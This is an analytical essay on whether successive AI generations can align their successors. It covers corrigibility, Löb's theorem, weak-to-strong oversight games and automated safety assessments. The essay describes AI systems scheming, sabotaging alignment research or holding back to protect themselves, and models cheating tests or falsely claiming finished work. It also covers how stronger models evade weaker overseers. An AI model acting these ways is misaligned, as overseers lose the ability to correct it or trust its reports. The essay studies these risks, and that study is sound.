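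These numbers are of little help to a developer in a race. A million copies of the weaker reasoner, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, would need 20 years even if they could divide the work perfectly. The restricted system also has an easier job than Agent 1. In iterated amplification, gradient descent still produces each new system, and Christiano told Yudkowsky that in practice he was nearly always discussing that case. Agent 1 has to invent an alignment technique for a training method that nobody has aligned before, and a question-answerer that is allowed to reflect only briefly is unlikely to do that. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore more serious for the delegation argument than for the agenda he was criticising.

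Christiano replied that the first system doesn't have to be perfect, and that people don't have to get it right on the first attempt because they can experiment on smaller systems whose failures do limited damage. He hoped for a system that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that people could not recover from, rather than one that reproduces exactly what people want. This goal would allow a very wide safety margin around the intended behaviour. It would work only if keeping the margin didn't make the task much harder for the system, and if developers could train the system to keep it.

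Another participant then described a system that spends 99% of its thinking on being cooperative and hides the other 1%, which it uses to work out whether it is still in training. Christiano agreed that this was the threat, but said people would not need to understand the system completely to detect it. He suggested that they could use adversarial training to provoke it, or tools to look inside the network for the hidden calculation, though both methods still needed research.

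### Slightly better than human researchers

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the order in which AI abilities would arrive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano predicted that AI systems would be useful for alignment before they were catastrophically dangerous. He expected them to suggest ideas, notice problems and propose changes, at least in a small way, well before they could double the pace of AI research. On this view, the first system doesn't need to be far smarter than humans. In the 2019 interview, he said he would like to create something slightly superhuman that would then work with him to produce something slightly smarter that is still friendly.

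Events since then have supported part of this prediction. AI systems gained research ability before causing a catastrophe, as Christiano expected, but not before becoming a serious danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 10 November 2026) reports that AI systems can write research papers from scratch and come up with new research ideas. Conitzer also asked a commercially available system to train a language model in its own environment, and it did so after a single general instruction, though the model was small and weak. But he also says a number of hacking incidents have made it indisputable that today's AI endangers cybersecurity.

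Even if the order is favourable, a developer has to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet significantly more competent than people. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that much better training data, perhaps from systems that learn by competing with themselves, could turn gradual progress into a jump, which would make it difficult to stop there. If the developer overshoots, its first automated researcher may already be the dangerous system Yudkowsky had in mind.

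Carlsmith argues that before people lose control of AI, someone will probably have a system that could do alignment research for them. An AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts, and would eventually need to do that research to keep its own successors on its side. But a system that can do the research might not be willing to. If it is scheming, meaning that it secretly works to gain power against its developers' wishes, it might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks a developer could avoid this if scheming doesn't arise, or if people detect and prevent it. Otherwise, people would have to get good research out of a system that is working against them, which he calls quite scary.

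An AI might also hold back for the less sinister reason that it fears its successor. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a system able to improve itself has much the same reasons as people to fear a more capable system. He expects most such systems to recognise the danger and avoid self-improvement, though some might miss it and others might solve alignment first. A refusal would be welcome if Agent 1 openly told its developer that it could not yet align anything trained with method B. If Agent 1 instead quietly slowed the research to protect itself, premise 1 would have failed. Even an open refusal would leave the developer without Agent 2, while rivals might go ahead.

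Yudkowsky would not accept a choice between the two kinds of research, since he has said that humanity should back off from AI and make people more intelligent before continuing. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancing human abilities, for example by simulating human brains on computers, but worries that it would require a longer slowdown of AI than anyone is likely to achieve. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to build Agent 1 if people can stop AI development for long enough. Otherwise, someone will probably build a similar system whether or not it is safe, and the developer is better off having worked on aligning it.

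### The last alignment work that people do

Conitzer's objection applies even if people can build a first system that is only slightly better than they are. He reports that automating alignment research has become popular among safety-minded people in and around the leading AI companies. He thinks getting help from AI is sensible, but says that fully automating the research seems a contradiction in terms, because creating the automated researcher is then "the last bit of alignment work we do". If people start the process and take no further part, the first system is either aligned with humanity or not.

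He considers one possible exception, which is that the automated researcher might simulate people faithfully and consult the simulations. This would arguably count as further human input. But nobody can do this at present, and an unfaithful simulation would rely on a learned model of what people are like, which would be part of the system whose alignment is in question.

Such a system would also need to be competent, because an aligned system can still build a dangerous successor by mistake. If people take no further part, the last system they build must be both well-intentioned and competent enough to keep getting alignment right without their help. Conitzer doubts that people can build such a system while they lack a clear idea of the scenarios they are guarding against. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start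 recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining quite different futures.

People can avoid that last step by staying involved. Carlsmith distinguishes automated alignment research from what he calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Even a superhuman alignment researcher might work under human supervision, continuing without waiting for approval while people followed the results and intervened when they saw a problem. People might then correct a flaw in Agent 1 after it had started work, which the fully automated version rules out.

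Conitzer doubts that people could stay usefully involved if progress were very fast or the judgements very complex. His example is a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to such simple systems, he thinks people will find it hard to resist a superhuman AI's claims about an even more capable one. He notes that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. A process designed in advance would probably not have covered those failures, which is a reason to keep people involved.

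Human involvement takes time. If Agent 1 finds an alignment technique for method B in two days, and the developer's reviewers take three weeks to understand it, the review accounts for over 90% of the delay. Carlsmith's arrangement removes much of this delay while Agent 1 is only doing research, because the developer can discard a bad result later. Training Agent 2 with an unreviewed technique is riskier, since a system more capable than its reviewers may not let them undo the mistake. The developer would have to require human approval before training Agent 2, and accept the three-week delay.

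## Whether alignment passes from one generation to the next

Premise 2 is that each aligned generation of AI systems can align the next, even if the next one is trained with a new method. This requires ability as well as good motives. Christiano said in one discussion that if he carried out a long computation, the computation could be unaligned even if he was aligned himself.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that Agent 1 wants an aligned successor and, if it does, a 96% chance that it builds one. The hand-over then succeeds about 95% of the time. If Agent 1 were certain to want an aligned successor, the success rate would rise only to 96%, which would remove about a fifth of the risk of failure.

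### Twenty hand-overs

Let *e* be the probability that each hand-over fails. If failures are independent, the probability that *n* hand-overs all succeed is (1 − *e*)^*n*.

| Failure rate per hand-over | 5 hand-overs | 20 hand-overs | 100 hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to define a half-life of control, the number of hand-overs after which the chance of having had no failures falls to one half. This is between 13 and 14 hand-overs at a failure rate of 5% per hand-over, and about 69 at 1%. A developer who wants a 90% chance of completing twenty hand-overs without a failure needs a rate of about 0.5%.

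Repairing failures early improves these figures a good deal. If people, or older systems they trust, catch and repair four out of five failures before the new system does any harm, a 5% failure rate per hand-over has the effect of a 1% rate. The chance of getting through twenty hand-overs then rises from 36% to 82%.

Repair is worth less if it comes after a misaligned system is in use. Suppose an aligned generation has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned one, and people have a 20% chance of repairing alignment at each generation after that. In the long run, the share of aligned generations settles at about 80%. But the other 20% are used while misaligned, and any of them might do something irreversible. The calculation also assumes that a misaligned system lets people repair it.

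The failures may not be independent, because every generation might inherit the same blind spot. For example, each might use a test for deception that misses one kind of deception. If there is a 5% chance of such a flaw and nothing else can go wrong, the chance that all twenty hand-overs succeed is 95%, far better than the 36% that independent 5% risks would give. The bad case is worse, though, because the flaw affects every generation and none of them can detect it to repair it. If each hand-over also has a separate 1% chance of failing, the chance that all succeed falls to 0.95 × 0.82, or about 78%. More care at each hand-over can't raise it above 95%.

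The failure rate will also vary with how the developer trains the successor. Suppose seventeen of the twenty hand-overs only add computation or refine a known method, and each has a 1% chance of failing. The other three use methods that remove something the old alignment techniques relied on, and each has a 20% chance of failing. The chance that all twenty succeed is then 43%, compared with 82% if every hand-over were as safe as the seventeen. Premise 2 therefore has an easy form, for successors trained by known methods, and a hard form, for successors like those from method B. A long record of success with the easy form is only weak evidence about the hard one.

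### Whether small errors shrink

A hand-over can pass on alignment with some errors, rather than succeeding or failing completely. Christiano thought these errors would tend to shrink from one generation to the next if the systems were corrigible. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls a system corrigible if it helps its operators find and correct mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, remain in control of it, and make sure all this continues.

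Agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences. If Agent 1 has a slightly distorted idea of what the developer wants and builds Agent 2 to match, the distortion will persist, and Agent 2 may add another. A corrigible Agent 1 instead prefers that Agent 2 share the developer's preferences. Agent 1 may know these only roughly, but it knows the developer wants that understanding to improve. Christiano compared a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

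Self-correction of this kind protects against many small errors but not against a single large one, and a new training method is the most likely source of a large one. Suppose a system stops accepting correction when its distortion passes 0.3, and each hand-over adds 0.02. If distortion starts at zero and none is removed, it passes 0.3 at the sixteenth hand-over. If each hand-over also removes a fifth of the distortion it inherits, the total levels off at 0.1. But a single hand-over that adds 0.35 takes the system past 0.3 wherever it started.

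Christiano expected corrigibility to come from "act-based" systems, which act on what their overseer wants in the short term. Such a system turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to. He thought a system would need only a crude model of people to predict that they want the button to work and don't want to be lied to, and that smarter systems would predict this more reliably. He was much less confident in a system that shares its operator's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. A slight difference in values would make that system and its operator adversaries.

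He conceded that some small changes to a system would surely make it stop being corrigible, so developers would have to build systems whose likely successors remain corrigible. He also conceded that learned corrigibility could itself fail on unusual inputs, and so did not protect against that kind of failure. He put the odds at about 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and use in their analysis.

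*Paul's research agenda FAQ* considers a hundred rounds of training in which each system copies the last and loses some detail. It argues that copying only gets each new system started, and that most of the assurance comes from training every system to the same standard as the original, by rewarding it for the overseer's approval and questioning it closely about its reasoning. Errors would then not pile up, because developers would compare the hundredth system with what people want rather than with the ninety-ninth system. This depends on the questioning working on every new system, and a method like B might stop it from working.

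Yudkowsky worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways after reconsidering the principle of corrigibility once it became more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it examines. His reply is more convincing for a system that grows gradually than for one that a developer trains from scratch by a new method, since the new system would not automatically inherit an earlier system's way of reasoning.

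*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* distinguishes Christiano's notion of corrigibility from an older one, in which engineers build a system to accept correction. On the older notion, nothing pulls the system back towards corrigibility itself. Errors shrink only in the sense that engineers who can still correct the system have a chance to improve its other properties. Another critic points out that a learning system changes all the time, and that its self-monitoring may miss some of the changes. A change might weaken the monitoring or the wish to stay corrigible, alter what the system takes corrigibility to mean, or do all of these at once. In the calculation above, the share of distortion that each hand-over removes could then fall over the generations.

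### Wei Dai's doubts about learning corrigibility

Christiano planned to have people supervise reasoning in small steps, partly because a long or strange input might mislead the supervisor. Wei Dai doubted that a system could safely learn corrigibility this way.

Dai thought the human sense of how to be helpful and keep someone else in control might work like a translator's skill. A good translator knows far more about a language than he or she can explain, and can use this knowledge only when looking at a whole sentence in context. If someone cuts the work into pieces too small to mislead anyone, the translator can no longer use that knowledge. In that case, an overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. Dai imagined asking an AI to make him some money and having it hack into his bank account undetected, because it didn't know that he considered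 this wrong.

The system might later learn the missing knowledge from outside sources, by reading books or asking people, for example. Dai thought the same problem would come up again, because showing people large pieces of a question risks corrupting them, while showing them small pieces keeps them from using most of what they know. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he didn't see how it could be.

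Christiano answered that hacking the bank would be a failure of competence. It would be incorrigible only if the system had hidden the theft because it knew its user would otherwise correct it, or had cut back the usual ways of asking for feedback. Incorrigible behavior like this requires the system to do something actively wrong, so he thought it was easier to avoid than ignorance. He also expected a competent system to avoid the bank mistake, and didn't think the mistake was severe enough to prevent later correction.

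He then said his plan required systems to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, researchers to work out whether and in what sense this makes errors shrink, and the systems to be competent enough to benefit. He thought Dai's doubts applied to avoiding incorrigible behaviour and even more to competence. This matters for premise 2 because the self-correcting effect then depends on ability as well as motive. An Agent 1 that means well but understands method B poorly may not be competent enough for the effect to begin.

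Christiano had described a system that works out what its user values and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. In the discussion, he explained that this second step was an example of a mistake, because a system that asks what is best by its current estimate has a reason to stop the user from changing that estimate. It should ask what it ought to do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to gather more information and accept correction. Dai had assumed that the system's picture of those values would include its uncertainty about them, and that the second step would account for it. He guessed that more than 80% of Christiano's readers had been confused too. If careful readers can confuse the two questions, a system might also learn the wrong one.

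In another exchange, a participant compared delegation to founders hiring a new chief executive. A chief executive who thinks very differently from the founders will misjudge which decisions are important enough to bring back to them. The participant argued that an AI that starts with a very different kind of mind could not learn how its user sees the world unless it was significantly smarter, and that it would then be hard to trust. Christiano rejected the argument's conclusion and three of its six steps, but not this one. This step is the most relevant to new training methods, because a system that reasons in vectors may resemble Agent 1 much less than an enlarged copy of Agent 1 would.

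### Why a system cannot prove that its successor is safe

Agent 1 might try to prove that there are no errors instead of hoping that they shrink. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this in their 2013 work on tiling agents. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent tiles itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself that can do the same.

Suppose that Agent 1 takes an action only if it has proved, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering building Agent 2, which would follow the same rule and also reason in *T*. Building Agent 2 is itself an action, so Agent 1 must first prove that it is safe. Agent 1 can't check all of Agent 2's actions in advance, since the point of building Agent 2 is that it will think of things Agent 1 has not. Agent 1 therefore needs a general guarantee that any action *T* proves safe really is safe.

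This looks like a modest request, because Agent 1 already relies on *T* for all its own decisions. But Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) sets out for any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (the standard formal theory of whole numbers), rules it out:

if *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X*", then *T* proves *X*.

Let *X* be the statement "it is safe to switch off the cooling at a nuclear power plant". If Agent 1 could prove the general guarantee, *T* would contain a proof that if *X* is provable in *T*, then *X* is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then contain a proof of *X*. The same argument applies to every other action, so Agent 2's proofs would not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. If *T* is a sound system, in which everything provable is true, Agent 1 can never prove the guarantee, and its own rule forbids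 it to build Agent 2.

Agent 1 could build a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because a strong system can prove that a suitably weaker one is sound. Agent 2 would then need a still weaker system for its own successor. With five systems, each able to prove the next one sound, the chain ends after four hand-overs. The successors are supposed to become more capable, but the logic they can use to justify themselves would become weaker.

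*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why trusting a successor is harder than approving an act. To approve an act, an agent only has to accept one judgement, but to delegate, it has to accept every judgement the successor might ever make. The paper reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid a descending chain, in which each agent has less deductive power than the one before. Each gives an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

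Researchers have also looked for logics that avoid the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two that do not. The obstacle therefore rules out the most obvious sort of guarantee, but it does not prove that safe succession is impossible.

### Trust short of proof

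Today's AI systems do not act on proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that the field's recent successes had come from statistical learning, after research shifted away from systems based on logic. It also argues that an agent's proofs about its surroundings would be no more reliable than statistical calculations because, unlike proofs in pure mathematics, they have to assume arbitrary prior probabilities.

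Probabilistic reasoning also removes the formal obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning. Agent 1 can assign a 99% probability to the claim that whatever Agent 2 judges safe is safe, without having to believe that everything is safe. Armstrong didn't show when an agent would actually trust its successor in this way, and Demski and colleagues tried to supply some first results.

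Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all situations at once. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its reward depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. They found this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything beforehand, which leaves no later agent to trust.

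Real successors will do new thinking, so Demski and colleagues want results that hold even if the first agent can't predict what the second will do, a requirement they call the Vingean Principle. Their next result comes closer to meeting it, because the agent chooses each response separately. But the result also assumes that the agent never gets stuck in a choice that is best locally and worse overall. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent in effect trusts itself by assuming that its own decisions are good.

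In these theorems, a self-modification replaces particular responses with others and always works as intended. Training a new network by an untried method is very different, because the main worry there is that the result will not be what anyone intended. Demski and colleagues say that their theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

Probabilistic trust therefore lets Agent 1 build a successor without contradicting itself, but it doesn't make the successor safe. A 99% probability at each hand-over compounds to the 82% in the table above, and that assumes the 99% is accurate. Agent 1 might have learned from hundreds of cases how often systems trained with method A go wrong, but it has no such record for method B. If each generation is overconfident for the same reason, they share a flaw that none of them can repair.

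People who discussed the tiling work worried about a "competence gap", in which a system can improve itself but can't yet judge the risk of doing so. One thought that a mind going through a billion modifications would need formal proofs for most of them, because ordinary human reasoning could not give enough confidence in each. By the formula above, a 90% chance of surviving a billion independent modifications requires a failure rate of about one in ten billion per modification. Twenty hand-overs would allow a far higher failure rate, so a developer who can keep the number of hand-overs small may not need proofs.

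### How far a weaker overseer can reach

Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. They set up games between a "Houdini", which tries to get past oversight, and a "Guard", which tries to stop it. They rated every model in both roles with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and estimated each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Under the Elo formula, a player wins half its games against an equal opponent and about 9% against one rated 400 points higher.

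They used four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer by talking.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program, which must still pass its tests, and the Guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, and another model decides what happens.

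Greater general ability helped the two sides in each game unequally. In Debate, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained almost nothing, and Wargames was much the same. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more. Stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they hid them no better.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Splitting a large gap in ability makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at the separate steps. To illustrate their formula with invented figures, suppose the final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, each point counts equally for both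 sides, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game when the two are equally able.

| Number of steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here. With more than four, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game doesn't favour the Guard at equal ability, one step is best. In three of the real games, the best number of steps rose as the gap grew. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best on either side of that range.

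Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates across a gap of 400 points were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they were lower still for stronger systems. The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues compare such estimates with the US requirement that nuclear reactors have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

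These numbers don't measure how often Agent 1 would fail to align Agent 2. The Houdinis were existing models instructed to misbehave, and nobody trained a successor. Agent 1 would also be able to change Agent 2's training, whereas a Guard can only judge what it sees. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues point out that real steps might compound each other's errors or reduce them. It also assumes that every system lies on the line fitted to today's models. A new training method might produce a system much better at evading oversight than its general ability suggests, and the chain would then have to be planned again from new measurements. The experiment is therefore evidence about the easy form of premise 2, and even there the results are not very reassuring.

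### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train one model on another's output, and iterated amplification depends on this step. It can pass on traits that nobody intended to pass on. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "teacher" model instructed to love cats could pass on that preference through lists of numbers. Even after the researchers removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, a "student" model trained on the lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

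If subliminal learning were a general property of training, a hidden flaw in Agent 1 could pass to Agent 2 through data that looked harmless to everyone who checked it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends heavily on details of the training. They worked mainly with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B, and generated 10,000 examples per dataset. They trained the student models with LoRA, a technique that takes little compute because it leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. The "rank" of the correction sets how much it can change the model.

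Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% of answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions. They concluded that this is an unstable way for traits to pass between models. It is unclear whether this conclusion holds for the larger commercial models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish how its training service works.

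The student here learned by a known method and was no more capable than its teacher, so this is again the easy form of the problem. The result still matters for the hard form, because whether a trait passed on depended on a setting as minor as the rank of the correction. Developers therefore can't assume that a good trait will survive one way of training the successor just because it survived another.

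### Measuring drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured drift more directly in *SAHOO*. They had the open model Qwen3-8B improve its work over up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and answering questions truthfully. After each cycle they computed an index of how far its behaviour had moved, combining changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and the statistical pattern of its output. They used a small set of trial tasks to set the index's alarm level at 0.44.

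The index averaged 0.335, rising early and levelling off within three to five cycles. Quality improved by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics but by only 3.8% in truthfulness, and all 170 violations of the safety rules came from the truthfulness tasks. More than half of these were fabrications. This pattern fits the worry that improvement is easiest where a program or an answer is either right or wrong, and that goals that are harder to check fall behind.

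The average is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run stopped whenever the index went above the alarm level. The other figures also call for caution, because Sahoo and colleagues say in one place that 27.5% of the tasks converged, meaning that the results stopped changing, and in another that 91.5% did. Their count, 173 of 189, matches the higher figure. Because the index measures changes in what the model writes, a system that was hiding a newly acquired goal might write much as before and so score well.

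In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that making one version of a model safe does not necessarily make the next version safe, so they automate the new work each version needs. In every round, their system attacks the current model to find weaknesses, tests combinations of training data and alignment techniques in small trials, and develops the most promising ones at full scale. It accepts the version with the largest gain in safety, provided that version still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. If no version qualifies, the process stops.

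Four models were tested against an attack that had not been used in training, in which the attacker adapts over several turns of conversation. On average, the attacks succeeded 86.01% of the time before the process and 31.45% afterwards. Against the most resistant of the leading commercial models tested, they succeeded 56.69% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues compare each new version's abilities with those of the original model rather than the version just before it, which would help in any chain of hand-overs. If each version could lose 1% of the previous version's ability, twenty rounds could lose 18% without breaking the rule. A fixed reference prevents this, and a developer could do the same for alignment by keeping a set of tests that no generation may change.

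This experiment comes closest of the four to premise 2, because an automated process does research to make the next version safer. But the next version is the same model after further training, not a more capable one. Zheng and colleagues' process chooses among techniques that researchers had already developed, and they kept the search procedure fixed from round to round. The experiment shows that automation can find a good combination of existing techniques for a known kind of system, but Agent 1 would have to invent a technique for a kind of system that nobody has studied.

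Researchers could test the hard form on a small scale by developing an unpublished training method, using it to train a small model with a hidden goal, and asking an AI system to find and remove the goal. The AI system would get the method and the model, but no technique designed for them. Because the researchers planted the goal, they could score the result, and repeating the test with many methods would give a rough estimate of how often removal fails. With a real method B, the developer wouldn't know in advance what hidden goal the model had, if any, and would have to judge Agent 1's work in some other way.

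## Whether AI systems can do alignment research that people can check

Premise 3 is that people can tell whether Agent 1 has aligned its successor. In the example, the developer's staff have to decide whether Agent 1's translations are faithful, and whether a faithful translator is enough to make Agent 2 safe to use. Experiments can partly answer the first question, at least on small models whose reasoning the staff have arranged in advance. To answer the second, the staff have to judge everything else that could go wrong.

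### Experiment, proof and judgement

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement has improved, such as a language model's error in predicting text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether the explanation fits the data. If they disagree, they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, they can only think and argue about a claim. Carlsmith doesn't class Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

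Alignment research contains all three. Developers can try to make a model flatter its users less often and measure whether it does. They can also do ordinary experimental science, such as giving a model a hidden objective and testing which auditing techniques reveal it. But no experiment today can show whether a list of possible dangers is complete, or whether a safety plan would work for systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, and experiments on AI models run at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual work, where people's record is much weaker. Alignment researchers don't even agree about which existing work in their field is good.

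He therefore wants developers to automate experimental alignment research first, then use large amounts of it to improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of a system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the system's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. In each case the researchers know the right answer, so they can test how well a form of oversight works before anyone relies on it where the answer is unknown.

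People can also gather evidence about whatever produced the research. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one that good. The same alibi would prove very little if it came from a superhuman liar. For AI systems, he suggests studying how behaviour carries over from tasks that people can grade to harder ones. If a system trained on easy physics problems also behaves well on moderately hard ones, that is some evidence of how it will behave on problems too hard for anyone to grade.

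Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first automated researchers requires no major conceptual advance. But he grants that the safety case for them is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. His tests also leave open the conceptual question of whether a form of oversight that helps physicists with string theory would help the developer's staff with method B.

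### One number for the next system

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, mainly concerns the step from many results to one estimate. It describes a programme much like the delegation argument. The developer first confirms that Agent 0 is not scheming. The paper defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent N then work with people to find out how to align Agent N+1. Finally, they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence.

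The developer wants an assessment that shows a low risk and is calibrated, meaning that if an assessor gave each of a thousand systems a 1% chance of scheming, about ten would turn out to be schemers. When the assessment is good enough, the developer releases Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The assessment must therefore also cover whether people will be able to judge the research that Agent N+1 produces.

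Early in the programme, agents run experiments while people set the direction and write the assessment. Later, agents invent the measures, propose research directions and write more and more of the assessment, while people review the results much as a funding body reviews the work it funds.

This programme can fail if Agent 0 is scheming and undermines the research. It can also fail if nobody finds a way to align Agent N+1, but then the developer knows this and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues focus instead on a third case, where every agent has worked honestly and the research looks convincing, but the assessment is wrong. An agent that wanted to sabotage the research could exploit the weaknesses that allow such errors, so people would need checks that catch sabotage as well as honest mistakes.

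### How honest research can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nearly everyone can recognise a bus in a picture, even though nobody can state exactly what makes the picture show one. The problem is fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

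Alignment has many of these tasks because developers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't give Agent 2 a chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. Instead, they score its answers on an honesty test, or study a small model that someone has trained to deceive, and then judge how much they can infer about Agent 2 from the result. Even work that seems clear-cut depends on such judgements. For example, an agent that automatically searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results.

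Scientists in other fields make bad judgements too, but later experiments usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. A developer who wrongly clears Agent 2 may not have 18 years to discover the mistake, because the misaligned system would already be in use.

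Human alignment researchers face the same difficulty, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why AI systems would make it worse. They give five reasons:

- Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might give a test file a name that tells the model under test what the test is for.
- Copies of one agent share their training and internal weights, so their errors are more alike than those of separate people.
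- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review carefully.
- Some solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

Training an agent on reviewers' approval could improve its research while making review less useful. Suppose the agent's papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 90 of them. If training removes exactly those 90, ten errors remain but reviewers catch none of them, so a developer might conclude that the research is flawless.

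Bowkis and colleagues support their case with figures from two companies' reports. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that systems produce misleading work under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how many errors get past reviewers, because the companies caught these cases. On that question, Bowkis and colleagues claim only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research.

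*Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests testing whether people can check AI research by giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, and seeing which flaws they catch. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find subtle ones. The post's author now thinks this design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. A measured catch rate would be more useful to a developer than further argument about whether reviewers can catch such errors.

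### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound within its stated limits. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the evidence were independent, the risk would be very low. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten fail.

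Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Agent 2 is scheming. Each paper reports a favourable result, which is three times as likely if Agent 2 isn't scheming as if it is. The papers also share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming Agent 2 would produce favourable results as often as an honest one. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

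| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming given the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
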